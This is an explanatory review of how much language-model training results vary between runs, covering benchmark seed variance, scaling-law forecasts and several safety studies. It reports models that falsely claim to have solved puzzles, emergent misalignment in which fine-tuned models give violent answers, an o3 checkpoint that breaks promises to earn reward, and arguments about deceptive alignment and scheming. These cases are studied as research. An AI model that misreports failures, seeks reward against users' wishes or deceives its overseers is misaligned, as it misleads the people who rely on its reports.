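Suppose a successful run scores 90 on some test and a failed run scores 10, and the chance of success rises steadily with size:

| Model size | Chance of success | Average over many runs | Laboratory A, one run per size | Laboratory B, one run per size |
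|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 30% | 34 | 10 | 90 |
| 3 | 50% | 50 | 10 | 90 |
| 4 | 70% | 66 | 90 | 90 |
| 5 | 90% | 82 | 90 | 90 |

The average rises by 16 points at each step. Laboratory A sees no progress until size 4 and concludes that the ability requires a model that large. Laboratory B puts the threshold at size 2. With these probabilities, a series of single runs shows one clean jump about 57% of the time. In most other cases the score falls at some point, so a larger model seems to have lost an ability that a smaller one had.

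In a counting experiment by Zhao and colleagues, one seed gave a nearly straight line across model sizes and another gave a sudden jump, even though the data and settings were the same.

On this account, the jump from one model to the next is real, because each model either has the ability or lacks it. But the size at which the jump appears depends partly on luck, so one series of models isn't enough to establish the smallest size at which an ability is possible. The explanation also doesn't cover every sudden change, since runs that succeeded at addition first appeared at a particular depth.

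### Evidence from models with billions of weights

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, pretrained ten models with 7 billion weights on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the starting weights. They report that the spread in benchmark scores between the models was generally well below the 95% margin of error from the limited number of test questions.

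This comparison makes the spread look smaller than it is, because a 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors while the spread is a single standard deviation. Dividing the margins by 1.96 puts them on the same scale:

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds (points) | Standard error from the number of questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 70.1% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
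| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 39.7% | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 11.9% | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 42.7% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 29.1% | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 1.5% | 0.23 | 0.14 |

If all ten models were equally good and their errors were independent, as in Jordan's classifiers, the spread between seeds should be no larger than the standard error. The first three tests are consistent with this. On BIG-Bench Hard and MATH, the spread is about 1.6 times the standard error, which suggests that luck with the questions doesn't fully explain the differences between models. The differences are still small, and none of the ten models clearly failed. But if 5% of runs went badly wrong, a sample of ten would include no failures about 60% of the time.

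Smaller models can vary more. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a model with 1.3 billion weights using eight seeds and found differences of 2 to 4 points on some tests. Substantial differences remained when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights changed. Scores on HellaSwag were relatively stable, as in the larger models. Allen-Zhu warns that a reported improvement of 2 points at this scale is often due to the seed.

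*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether language models benefit from training on artificial sequences of symbols before training on text. In models with 3 billion weights, the method raised the average score by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points across three seeds, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. A researcher with only one run could have concluded, depending on the seed, that the method harms grammar or that it helps.

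### What remains unknown at the frontier

Developers rarely pretrain a frontier model more than once, and they publish the results of doing so even more rarely. DeepSeek-V4 was trained on about 150 times as many tokens as each of the models by Madaan and colleagues, so even the largest of these experiments is much smaller than current frontier training runs.

The trend with size is not clear enough to predict how much frontier models would differ. Larger Pythia models agreed more in their word predictions and learned simple abilities more reliably. Yet both outlier runs were at the largest size, and BERT-large varied far more than BERT-base. Zhao and colleagues found that runs split mostly when a model was just large enough, or had just enough data, to learn a task. If this holds at the frontier, separately pretrained models would agree on abilities that have long been easy for them and differ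 on the newest ones, which are often the ones developers most want to know about. Nobody has published the repeated runs at that scale needed to test this.

*Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of how to make benchmark results more reliable, uses the variation among the last few checkpoints of one run because measuring the variation between seeds takes too much compute for large models. The checkpoint method needs almost no extra compute and is a reasonable way to estimate how much a score fluctuates late in training. But if the model didn't learn an ability in that run, all the checkpoints would lack it, and their scores would agree closely.

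## Safety-relevant behaviour across repeated post-training runs

Post-training needs far less computation than pretraining, so researchers can repeat it often enough to see how much the results vary. Feng and colleagues made the most thorough measurements of this variation. They measured failure disclosure, the rate at which a model admits that its answer failed.

### The number task and its reward

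The main task is a number puzzle called Countdown. The model receives four numbers and must reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing them, using each number exactly once. For example, if the numbers are 3, 5, 18 and 19 and the target is 10, one solution is 18 − (19 + 5)/3. A program checks every answer exactly, so it is clear which attempts failed.

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 example searches. Of these, 865 ended in a correct solution and 135 ended in an accurate statement that no solution had been found. The fine-tuned model reported about 68% of its failures on the test puzzles.

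The model then went through 300 steps of reinforcement learning. At each step it wrote eight answers to each of four puzzles, and a puzzle affected the update only if some of its answers were right and others wrong. The reward depended only on solving the puzzle, so a wrong answer scored the same whether the model admitted failure, said nothing or claimed success.

In some answers, the model wrote that it had found no exact solution. In others, it gave an expression such as 18 + 19 − 3 × 5, which equals 22, without comment. In one case, it wrote that it had verified a way to reach 10, then gave an expression that equals 15 and uses one of the numbers twice.

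The researchers calculated failure disclosure without the few wrong answers that were cut off at the length limit. Each rate comes from 480 answers, 24 for each of 20 fixed puzzles.

### Twenty runs of one recipe

Across the 20 seeds, disclosure ranged from 26% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 18.5 percentage points. That is 3.9 times the standard deviation of success, which was 4.7 points.

Sampling randomness explains little of the spread in disclosure rates between runs, since each rate is based on roughly 280 wrong answers and has a standard error of about three points. The runs may not differ in skill at all, however. When every model tried 100 puzzles at temperature zero, success rates varied no more than expected from testing on so few puzzles, as with Jordan's image classifiers.

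A developer could not have used puzzle scores to pick out the models that admit failure most often, because the correlation between puzzle scores and rates of admitting failure was about −0.03. Checking the runs halfway through would not have helped much either, because the models' ranking by how often they admitted failure at step 150 had a correlation of only 0.14 with the ranking at step 300.

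The average admission rate fell only slightly during training, from 68% to 63%, with ten runs ending above the starting model and ten below it. The standard deviation across runs grew from 6.1 points at step 15 to 18.5 at step 300. The behaviour that replaced admissions also varied between runs, with false claims of success making up between 9% and 28% of failures.

Some of the measured spread is probably variation in wording. The main detector looks for phrases such as "unable to find" and "closest", so it misses admissions that use other words. In a check of 97 answers, a human reader agreed with the detector on 80. With the broadest combination of detectors, the standard deviation of disclosure falls to 11.3 points, which is still 2.4 times the spread in success.

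The choice of puzzles could also have exaggerated the result, since Feng and colleagues had picked 20 puzzles that the starting model failed and admitted failing. They therefore tested the same 20 runs on 80 other puzzles. Disclosure on those puzzles ranged from 12% to 88%, so the selection doesn't explain the spread.

### Other models and tasks

A second set of 20 runs, from a separately fine-tuned copy of the same model, gave a similar range of disclosure, from 17.1% to 89.5%. Feng and colleagues then changed the model, the task and the learning algorithm:

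| Model and task | Runs | Failure disclosure | Success | Spread of disclosure divided by spread of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, number puzzles | 20 | 25.7–90.3% | 34.0–49.0% | 3.9 |
| OLMo-2-1B, number puzzles | 20 | 7.2–90.3% | 37.5–49.2% | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shortest path through a grid | 20 | 0–98.6% | 46–61% | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, number puzzles | 19 | 0–77.0% | 15.0–56.1% | 2.3 |
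| Qwen2.5-32B, number puzzles | 8 | 5.6–62.8% | 30.2–61.9% | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, number puzzles, a different algorithm (PPO) | 8 | 67.3–81.4% | 22.7–26.3% | 3.6 |

Disclosure still varied widely in the models with 7 and 32 billion weights, but so did success. These results show that the instability can persist in larger models, but they are weaker evidence that disclosure is much less reproducible than skill, because puzzle scores also differed greatly between training runs of the 7-billion-weight model.

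The largest model, with 32 billion weights, had no training in admitting failure. Its prompt included an instruction to report failures, but its disclosure still varied across eight runs. This addresses the objection that the smaller models' habit of admitting failure might be unusually easy to disturb because Feng and colleagues had only just taught it, with 135 examples. The phrase detector undercounts the largest model's admissions. After reading its answers blind, Feng and colleagues estimated that its true disclosure rate ranged from about 17% to 100% across the runs.

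Runs with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, had a range of only 14 points. They also solved far fewer puzzles, so it is unclear whether the algorithm or the slower learning made the range smaller.

Some models did not show the large spread. Disclosure stayed high in all three runs of Phi-4, even though success varied substantially, and three runs of Gemma-2-2B did not reproduce the pattern either. Three runs could miss a large spread by chance, though. If disclosure in the main experiment roughly follows a bell curve, three of those runs picked at random would land within 15 points of one another about one time in six. Feng and colleagues conclude that outcome-based training does not always produce large variation, but that such variation is worth checking for.

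The results also come from a single point in training, step 300. Three of the 1.5-billion-weight runs continued to step 600, where the main detector found admissions in 4%, 0% and 0% of failures. This is consistent with disclosure declining at a different speed in each run until the rates converge. But five runs of the 7-billion-weight model still ranged from 0% to 91.8% at step 600, and these runs are too few to show whether the rates eventually converge.

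Feng and colleagues chose simple tasks so that they could be certain which answers were wrong. The drawback is that nobody knows how common the same instability is in deployed systems, where users ask for many other things and no program can check most of the answers.

### What sends the runs apart

A new seed changes the order of the puzzles and every random draw, so comparing seeds can't show which difference matters. Feng and colleagues therefore held the seed and the data fixed and changed only how the chip divides its work. The chip can process the 32 answers in each update one at a time, all at once, or in equal groups, and the choice affects only the rounding.

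| Answers processed together | Failure disclosure | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6% | 46.3% |
| 2 | 51.9% | 35.4% |
| 4 | 83.6% | 43.5% |
| 8 | 78.7% | 41.2% |
| 16 | 84.8% | 36.5% |
| 32 | 64.4% | 32.7% |

When only rounding changed, the disclosure rate varied by 66 percentage points, about as much as it did across 20 seeds. Five reruns of one configuration gave identical results, which rules out another, uncontrolled source of randomness. Changing the GPU type had a similar effect. One run ended with a disclosure rate of 78.7% on an Nvidia B200 and 20.4% on an H200, although success was similar on both.

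The table has one run per row, so it can't show that any group size leads to more honesty. The rows would probably come out in a different order with another seed.

In a check that started two configurations from the same state, their first updates pointed in almost the same direction and differed by only about 2% of their length. Reinforcement learning gives such a difference an extra way to grow, because slightly different weights sometimes lead the model to write a different answer, which it then trains on.

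Runs can also diverge late in training. When ten runs continued from the same halfway state and differed only in their later random draws, the final models' disclosure rates ranged from 11.2% to 88.0%.

This was the widest range in eight such tests, four of which measured disclosure and four the use of a meaningless code phrase. The other three disclosure tests gave ranges of 27 to 36 points, and in two of the four disclosure tests the continuations had only 60 steps left. Across all eight tests, the median standard deviation was 10 points, a little over half the figure for whole runs with different seeds. A developer who has measured disclosure halfway through a run therefore still knows rather little about how the run will end.

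One possible cause of the spread was how the update penalises wrong answers. When some answers to a puzzle are right and others wrong, the update makes everything in the wrong ones less likely, including an honest admission at the end. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, Feng and colleagues exempted the admission from this penalty, and disclosure rose by 19 points on average.

Larger follow-ups did not confirm the effect. Two experiments on number puzzles, with 15 and 20 pairs of runs, showed average increases of about 5 points, and 20 pairs on the grid task showed a decrease of about 1 point. None of these changes was distinguishable from zero. The pilot, with only three pairs of runs, had given a misleading result even though its 95% interval excluded zero. Removing the penalty did not narrow the spread either, and it lowered success by about 6 points.

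Feng and colleagues also looked for the place in an answer where the runs differ. Nearly all models reached a point, after their last attempt, where an admission could begin, but some began one much more often than others. In the fine-tuning examples, admissions start in a new paragraph, so the researchers inserted a paragraph break at that point and let the models continue. This raised average disclosure at step 300 of the main recipe from 71% to 83% and reduced the standard deviation across the ten runs tested from 15.6 points to 6.9.

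Adding a message that the attempt had failed made the runs no more consistent than the paragraph break alone did. Supplying the first two words of an admission raised disclosure by a further 14 points. In this format, the step that varies across runs seems to be starting the admission, and information about the failure matters less. The break is an unnatural cue, since the models would have produced it there less than once in a thousand times. The experiment doesn't show whether the models that didn't disclose the error had any internal sign of it.

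### A neutral phrase with and without a rule

Admitting failure might be a special case, perhaps because models learn to avoid sounding unsuccessful. To test this, Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with "Thanks for the question," a phrase unrelated to failure. They put it at the start of half the solved examples and half the failed ones, chosen arbitrarily. After fine-tuning, the model used the phrase in 49% of its answers, and the reward did not depend on whether it did.

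After reinforcement learning, the share of answers containing the phrase ranged from 0% to 90% across the 20 runs. The phrase is polite wording that carries no information about success, yet its use had become at least as unpredictable as honesty about failure.

The researchers then added a rule for when to use the phrase. Every prompt ended with either "Marker: A" or "Marker: B", and the fine-tuning examples included the phrase after A and never after B. The marker was unrelated to whether the model solved the puzzle, and the reward still did not depend on the phrase. At step 150, all 20 runs followed the rule perfectly. At step 300, 19 did, and the other followed it 99.3% of the time.

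This is good evidence that a behaviour's meaning does not determine how much the behaviour varies. Feng and colleagues attribute the contrast to how firmly training specifies when the behaviour should occur. Use of the phrase is underspecified because a model can earn the full reward with or without it.

Part of the contrast follows from arithmetic, however. Training that divides the odds of a behaviour by seven lowers its rate from 50% to 12.5%, but from 99.9% only to 99.3%. Equal training pressure can therefore change the rate of a habit that starts near 50% much more than that of a rule the model already follows almost without exception.

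The firmness of the rule also doesn't explain every case. In further experiments, the examples of failure ended in a fixed sentence, which was either an admission or a piece of nonsense:

| Sentence that marks a failure | Range across 20 runs |
|---|---|
| "I was unable to find an exact solution with these numbers." | 41–91% |
| "I haven't found an exact solution for this one." | 19–91% |
| "Roses are red, violets are blue." | 10–91% |
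| "A copper kettle rests on the kitchen shelf." | 59–94% |

All four sentences had the same role, yet the standard deviation for the sentence about the roses was twice that for the one about the kettle. A developer could not have predicted from a sentence's meaning or its rule which one would be more stable.

This is a safety concern because many desirable habits, like the phrase without a rule, are not covered by the reward. A reward for solving problems does not measure whether the model expresses doubt, reports shortcuts or stays polite. Developers can reward a habit directly if they know how to score it, and Feng and colleagues narrowed the spread across runs with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Both methods require someone to realise that the habit needs protecting.

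### Emergent misalignment on two seeds

Emergent misalignment is a more alarming change in behaviour. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including some about wanting to hurt people.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested how widespread this is. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion weights, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on secure code, because any fine-tuning can weaken safety training. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10. Given the opening "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", a model trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship,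 while the same model trained on insecure code described an armed attack.

The researchers ran the experiment with two seeds and counted a model as misaligned if its average score was significantly lower after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. Two models met this criterion with both seeds, three with only one, and seven with neither.

| Model | Loss of alignment, first seed | Loss of alignment, second seed | Significant on |
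|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 points | 4.42 points | Both |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | Both |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | Second only |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 | Second only |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 | Second only |

Two seeds are too few to estimate precisely how often a recipe produces misalignment. If it did so in half of all runs, there would be a 25% chance of seeing misalignment in both seeds and a 25% chance of seeing it in neither. At the 95% confidence level, misalignment in both seeds is compatible with any true rate above about 16%, and misalignment in neither is compatible with any rate below about 84%. A model that showed no misalignment in either seed could therefore still become misaligned in a good share of further runs.

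The three models in the middle group do not prove that the seed decides whether misalignment appears. One seed's result can fall just above the threshold for significance and the other's just below it without the two being reliably different. With one seed, for example, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had a loss of 2.29 points, which was significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. That implies a standard error of roughly 0.9 to 1.2 points. If the other seed has a similar error, the difference between the seeds has a standard error of 1.3 to 1.7 points. The actual difference is 0.95 points, which chance in the answers could easily produce.

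All three of these models also lost alignment on the seed that missed the threshold. DeepSeek-V3.1 has the largest gap between seeds in the table, 1.36 points, but counts as consistent because both its results are far above the threshold. The results fit a tendency towards misalignment that is strong in some models and weak in others. How much this tendency varies between runs of the same model is still unknown.

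Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment generally increased with model size, and the two consistent cases were both models with more than 200 billion weights. Size alone was not enough, since DeepSeek-V3.1-Base has as many weights as DeepSeek-V3.1.

The type of training data mattered more. All 12 models became significantly misaligned when trained on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code. The test sentences deal with harm and safety, so bad medical advice is much closer to what they measure than insecure code is. This resembles the contrast between the phrase with a rule and the phrase without one, although the consistency here is across models, not across repeated runs of one model.

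### How the data can mimic a cure

Conflicting reports about emergent misalignment can also come from small differences in the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then sound advice, then the risky advice again. After each stage, they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another model judge the answers.

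Training on the risky advice made the model misaligned, as earlier researchers had found. Training on only 40 examples of sound advice then removed most of the harmful answers, and a second round of risky advice did not bring them back. A small amount of good data seemed able to reverse the misalignment and even prevent it from returning.

Rao and colleagues then noticed that the sound answers in their dataset were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. They conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier papers suggest. But they did reproduce the misalignment, so their results do more to weaken claims that it is easy to cure.

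One proposed warning sign is a sudden turn in the direction the weights move. This turn appeared around step 200 of the first round of training on risky advice but not in the later rounds, so it did not reliably accompany the harmful behaviour.

These experiments compare different recipes, so they don't measure run-to-run variation. They do show that two laboratories can get different results from what looks like the same recipe because of a factor neither thought to control. Running more seeds would not reveal that factor.

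### Truthfulness and written reasoning

Safety scores other than emergent misalignment can also depend on the seed. Schreiber and Goldstein tested their fine-tuned models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite answers based on common false beliefs. After training on insecure code, four of the open models became significantly less truthful on both seeds, and five did so on only one. For those five, missing the significance threshold on one seed is weak evidence that the seeds differ.

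The timing of the drop in truthfulness suggests more strongly that runs differ. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base learned the whole coding task before it became significantly less truthful, but with the other it had learned only about 6% of the task. Llama-3.1-70B also became less truthful early with one seed and late with the other. A developer who planned to stop training before truthfulness fell would have had plenty of time in one run but almost none in the other.

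Variation between seeds can also hide the effect of a safety measure. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each moment whether to speak or stay silent. The assistant, based on the model Qwen3-8B, writes out its reasoning before each decision. The reasoning helps an overseer only if it influences the decision, so the researchers compared two rewards. One rewarded correct decisions, and the other added a 30% bonus when a correct decision depended on the complete reasoning, meaning the assistant decided differently if the reasoning stopped partway.

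On a quality score from 0 to 1 that weights speaking and silence equally, the model trained with the bonus scored 0.549, the one trained without it 0.520, and the untrained model 0.536. Mendi and Bent treat these scores as indistinguishable because, when they repeated the training without the bonus on three seeds, the runs differed from one another by more than the models trained with and without the bonus did. With only one run of each, someone could have concluded that the bonus helps and that training without it does slight harm.

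How much the reasoning influenced the decision also varied between runs, and the bonus did not measurably increase that influence. Three seeds are too few to estimate the variation well, but they were enough to show that comparing single runs would have been unreliable.

### Five runs that agreed

Not every fine-tuned behaviour varies this much. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies whether models do what they expect a grader to reward even when users or developers want something else. The researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on invented documents in which, for instance, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies write code in the style the grader supposedly prefers, the model is reward-seeking.

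Most of the published rates come from a single fine-tuning run per setting, so the researchers repeated one setting five times to measure how much the result varied. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and drew a new sample of documents each time. The share of answers in the measured coding style ranged from 82% to 88% partway through training and from 82% to 86% at the end. The effects they report elsewhere are typically 30 to 60 percentage points.

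Even this small range may overstate the differences between the runs. Each rate comes from about 200 to 245 answers, which gives a standard error of around 2.5 points. Five models with the same true rate would typically show a range of nearly 6 points from sampling alone, so the data provide no evidence that the five runs differed.

Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that this was a weak test. Any two document samples shared more than 80% of their documents, so fully independent samples could produce more variation. The five runs also used an earlier version of the method, on one model and one coding habit. However, they chose this setting because it had been unusually sensitive to the data in earlier trials.

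Two features of the training may explain why these runs agreed while those of Feng and colleagues did not. Thousands of documents discussed the exact habit that the researchers measured, leaving little about it unspecified. The training text was also fixed in advance, so a small difference in the weights could not change what the model trained on next. Nobody has tested which matters more.

The repeats also cover only the measurements. The study's main finding concerns a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. A late checkpoint broke a promise in 87% of trials after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task, and in 9% after reading that it rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. All the o3 checkpoints come from one run, which Højmark and colleagues list as a limitation. Five consistent measurements make it more credible that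 reward-seeking grew during that run, but another run of the same recipe might have produced more or less of it.

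## What can be predicted before a training run

Developers can forecast the final loss of a large training run to within about 1%, sometimes before the run starts. They are worse at forecasting particular abilities, and worse still at forecasting behaviour, such as whether a model will disclose its failures.

### Forecasting the loss

To fit a scaling law, developers train a series of small models with matching recipes, then extend the curve of their final losses to larger ones. The usual curve is a power law,

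L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

where C is compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the run. L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. The second term is the reducible loss. Multiplying the compute by a given number always shrinks the reducible loss by the same factor.

Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, quote the curve that Microsoft fitted for the series of models leading up to MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion weights:

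L(C) = 0.696 + 0.428 × (C / 10²²)^(−0.177)

Training takes about six operations per token for each weight that the token uses. MAI-Base-2 uses 80 billion of its weights for any one token and trained on 50 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The largest of the smaller models in the series used about 130 times less, or 1.8 × 10²³. The curve gives these losses:

Smaller model: 0.696 + 0.256 = 0.952

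MAI-Base-2: 0.696 + 0.108 = 0.804

Using 130 times the compute therefore removes 58% of the reducible loss.

Bu and colleagues forecast the whole loss curve of MAI-Base-2. They relied on the fact that loss curves from models of different sizes nearly coincide when rescaled, which the K2-Horizon team also saw. Their forecast of the final loss was within 0.3% of the actual value. On Microsoft's curve, a 0.3% difference in loss corresponds to about 13% of the compute. But they made the forecast after the run was over, and they used three of its early checkpoints.

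Other teams registered their forecasts before training. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page for one of the project's open language models, describes a forecast registered for a run with 25 billion weights. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and was within 0.2% of the final loss. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives a registered loss of 2.252 for another Marin model, with 129 billion weights. The final loss was lower. The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a curve to results from small models of particle physics data, then trained five larger models with up to 113 times the compute. The largest prediction error was 0.66%.

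These forecasts get less accurate the further they extrapolate because, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains, any error in the exponent α has a larger effect. If the true exponent differs from the fitted one by 0.01, the predicted reducible loss will be off by nearly 5% at 100 times the compute and by nearly 10% at 10,000 times. Accuracy also depends on the choice of curve. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), a power law fitted to models with up to 4 billion weights missed the losses of larger models by 1.34% on average, while a more flexible curve missed by 0.79%.

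The smaller models also have to be well tuned. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 to 268 million weights and tried many combinations of settings at each size. When they kept the best of only four combinations, the results followed no visible law. With 64 combinations, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and an accurate law required 256. Small models are the hardest to tune. About 8% of random settings came close to the best result at 4 million weights, compared with 28% at 134 million.

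Loss is predictable partly because of how developers set up their runs. Bu and colleagues use the same number of tokens per weight and the same shape of learning-rate schedule at every model size, and they reduce the learning rate and weight decay in a fixed way as runs get longer. A scaling law forecasts the loss of a large run if that run follows the same rules and nothing goes wrong.

### Why particular abilities are harder

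Most users care about what a model can do, not its loss. To forecast abilities, developers often forecast the loss first and then convert it into a test score. Marin does this for an exam, a programming test and a set of school mathematics problems.

The second step is less reliable. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives two reasons. Averaging the loss over all tokens hides the changes that matter for a task, and no single type of curve fits every task. For example, suppose 1% of tokens are the answers to sums, and the loss on those tokens falls from 2.0 to 0.5. The typical probability of the right answer rises from 14% to 61%, but this lowers the average loss by only 0.015. The paper proposes training a neural network to forecast task scores from the losses on individual tokens.

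*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) predicted how often a model would solve a problem within a given number of attempts. The forecasts were reliable only if the largest model in the fit was trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. Even then, the error in the logarithm of the success rate was around 10%, so if the true rate is 40%, the forecast would be between about 37% and 44%. For a rare success with a true rate of 1%, the forecast could be from 0.6% to 1.6%.

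Loss may still determine a model's abilities, even when nobody knows in advance how to predict them from it. Lourie and colleagues build on evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they reach the same loss, whatever their size or architecture. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that runs that repeated their data and runs that added paraphrases of it fell on a single curve relating loss to test performance.

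A model's loss is a good predictor of abilities that improve gradually, but it poorly predicts an ability that some runs have only just begun to learn. In the 80 exam runs by Zhao and colleagues, the distribution of losses had one smooth peak, but the scores fell into two clusters.

### Differentiating through a training run

A different approach starts from an existing run and predicts how it would have ended if it had been set up slightly differently. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) treat the entire run as a function whose input is some part of the training setup and whose output is a number measured on the finished model. The gradient of this function is called a metagradient.

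To apply this to data, give each training example i an importance cᵢ that multiplies its loss. Ordinary training sets every cᵢ to 1, and setting one to 0 removes that example. If f is the finished model's loss on a test question, the metagradient ∂f/∂cᵢ measures how f responds to a small change in cᵢ. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, predict the effect of removing a set S of examples as

change in f ≈ −Σ ∂f/∂cᵢ

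where the sum covers the examples in S.

The method extrapolates in a straight line from the original run, so it is accurate only for small changes. In the one-weight network, suppose 99 examples have the loss (w − 3)² and one has the loss (w − 5)². Training settles at the average, w = 3.02. The metagradient of w for the odd example is 0.0198, so the method predicts that training without it would give 3.02 − 0.0198 = 3.0002. The correct value is 3. With only one example of each kind, training settles at 4, and the method predicts 3.5 without the odd example, but the correct value is still 3.

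Computing a metagradient means going backwards through the run one step at a time, and each step requires the exact state of training at that point. Saving every state would take too much storage. Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few states and recomputes the rest by re-running stretches of training. It divides the run into k stretches, divides each of those in the same way, and so on. For a run of T steps, it needs roughly k logₖ(T) saved states and 1 + logₖ(T) times the training computation. With 1,024 steps and k = 32, that is about 64 states and three runs' worth of training. The algorithm depends on deterministic training, because the recomputed states must match those of the original run.

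On ordinary recipes, Engstrom and colleagues often got metagradients, the slopes of the final result with respect to the training setup, that were infinite or useless in practice. The result can change so erratically with the setup that its slope at one point reveals little about nearby points. They therefore made the recipe smoother and checked it by training three times, shifting the setup by the same small amount between runs. If the recipe is smooth enough, the two resulting changes should be about equal.

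Ilyas and Engstrom found a simpler remedy: train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that networks are most sensitive at the beginning of training, but the method cannot account for the data used in those first steps.

To test MAGIC, researchers removed random subsets of the training data, retrained, and compared the real losses with the predicted ones. With 1% of the data removed, the correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions. The best earlier methods reached only 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, up to a maximum of 20%.

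The starting weights, the data order and every other source of randomness stayed fixed. The near-perfect correlations therefore apply to small changes around one completed run and don't help predict a run with a new seed. Each test question also requires three to five times the compute of the original training.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation needed when there are many questions. One backward pass can handle any weighted sum of the questions' losses, so they choose a few informative sums and estimate the separate effects from those. On the same type of image classifier and on a language model with 92 million weights, their method outperformed others that used the same number of passes.

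### Predicting alignment scores

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of emergent misalignment in a model before the fine-tuning that causes it. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights on narrow sets of bad answers, such as insecure code and risky financial advice. The fine-tuned models then gave harmful answers to some unrelated questions but not to others. The researchers collected at least 50 answers to each of 320 questions about harmful topics and 1,414 everyday questions, and had other language models score how harmless the answers were.

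They then ran the models from before this fine-tuning on each question and recorded their activations, the numbers computed inside the network. A linear formula based on these activations explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in the later scores. Even at 50%, the typical error is 71% as large as the error from guessing the average score for every question.

The formula also could not be used before fine-tuning, because it had to be fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on some questions before it could predict the scores on the others. It could help testers find the questions most likely to draw out harmful answers, but it does not predict whether a new run will produce misalignment or how two runs will differ.

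A stricter test is to predict the result of an experiment before anyone runs it. In the appendices to *Without specific countermeasures*, Cotra asks for this when discussing models that do whatever earns the highest reward, even misleading the people who give it. Cotra argues that anyone who expects a powerful model not to behave this way is claiming to know a particular way that training consistently falls short of the highest reward. Researchers would have to predict such shortcomings correctly many times to make the claim convincing.

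Marin's registered forecasts are a start on predicting a run's loss before training. Even a pilot experiment can mislead about how a model will behave, as Feng and colleagues found when they penalised wrong answers but not admissions of failure.

### Path dependence

Researchers could try to work out from general principles which kind of model training will produce, instead of testing guesses one by one. Whether this is possible depends on the degree of path dependence, which *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process.

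Some of the interest in predicting training outcomes comes from a worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because this helps it achieve some other aim later. Such a model acts the same in training as one that really shares its developers' aims, so the training score can't distinguish them. Hubinger, in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), argues that the outcome depends on the biases of training, meaning which of several equally successful solutions it tends to find.

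If path dependence is low, training reaches much the same solution by any route, and researchers can ask which solution is simplest. If it is high, they have to ask what a model learns first, how many changes each solution requires, and how much each change improves the score. Carlsmith points out in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that arguments about the route may be irrelevant if training in effect compares the finished models directly.

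High path dependence would have some advantages for safety. Hebbar and Hubinger note that a check halfway through training would stay valid, and a small correction early on could have a lasting effect. But two laboratories using nearly the same training recipe could end up with differently aligned models.

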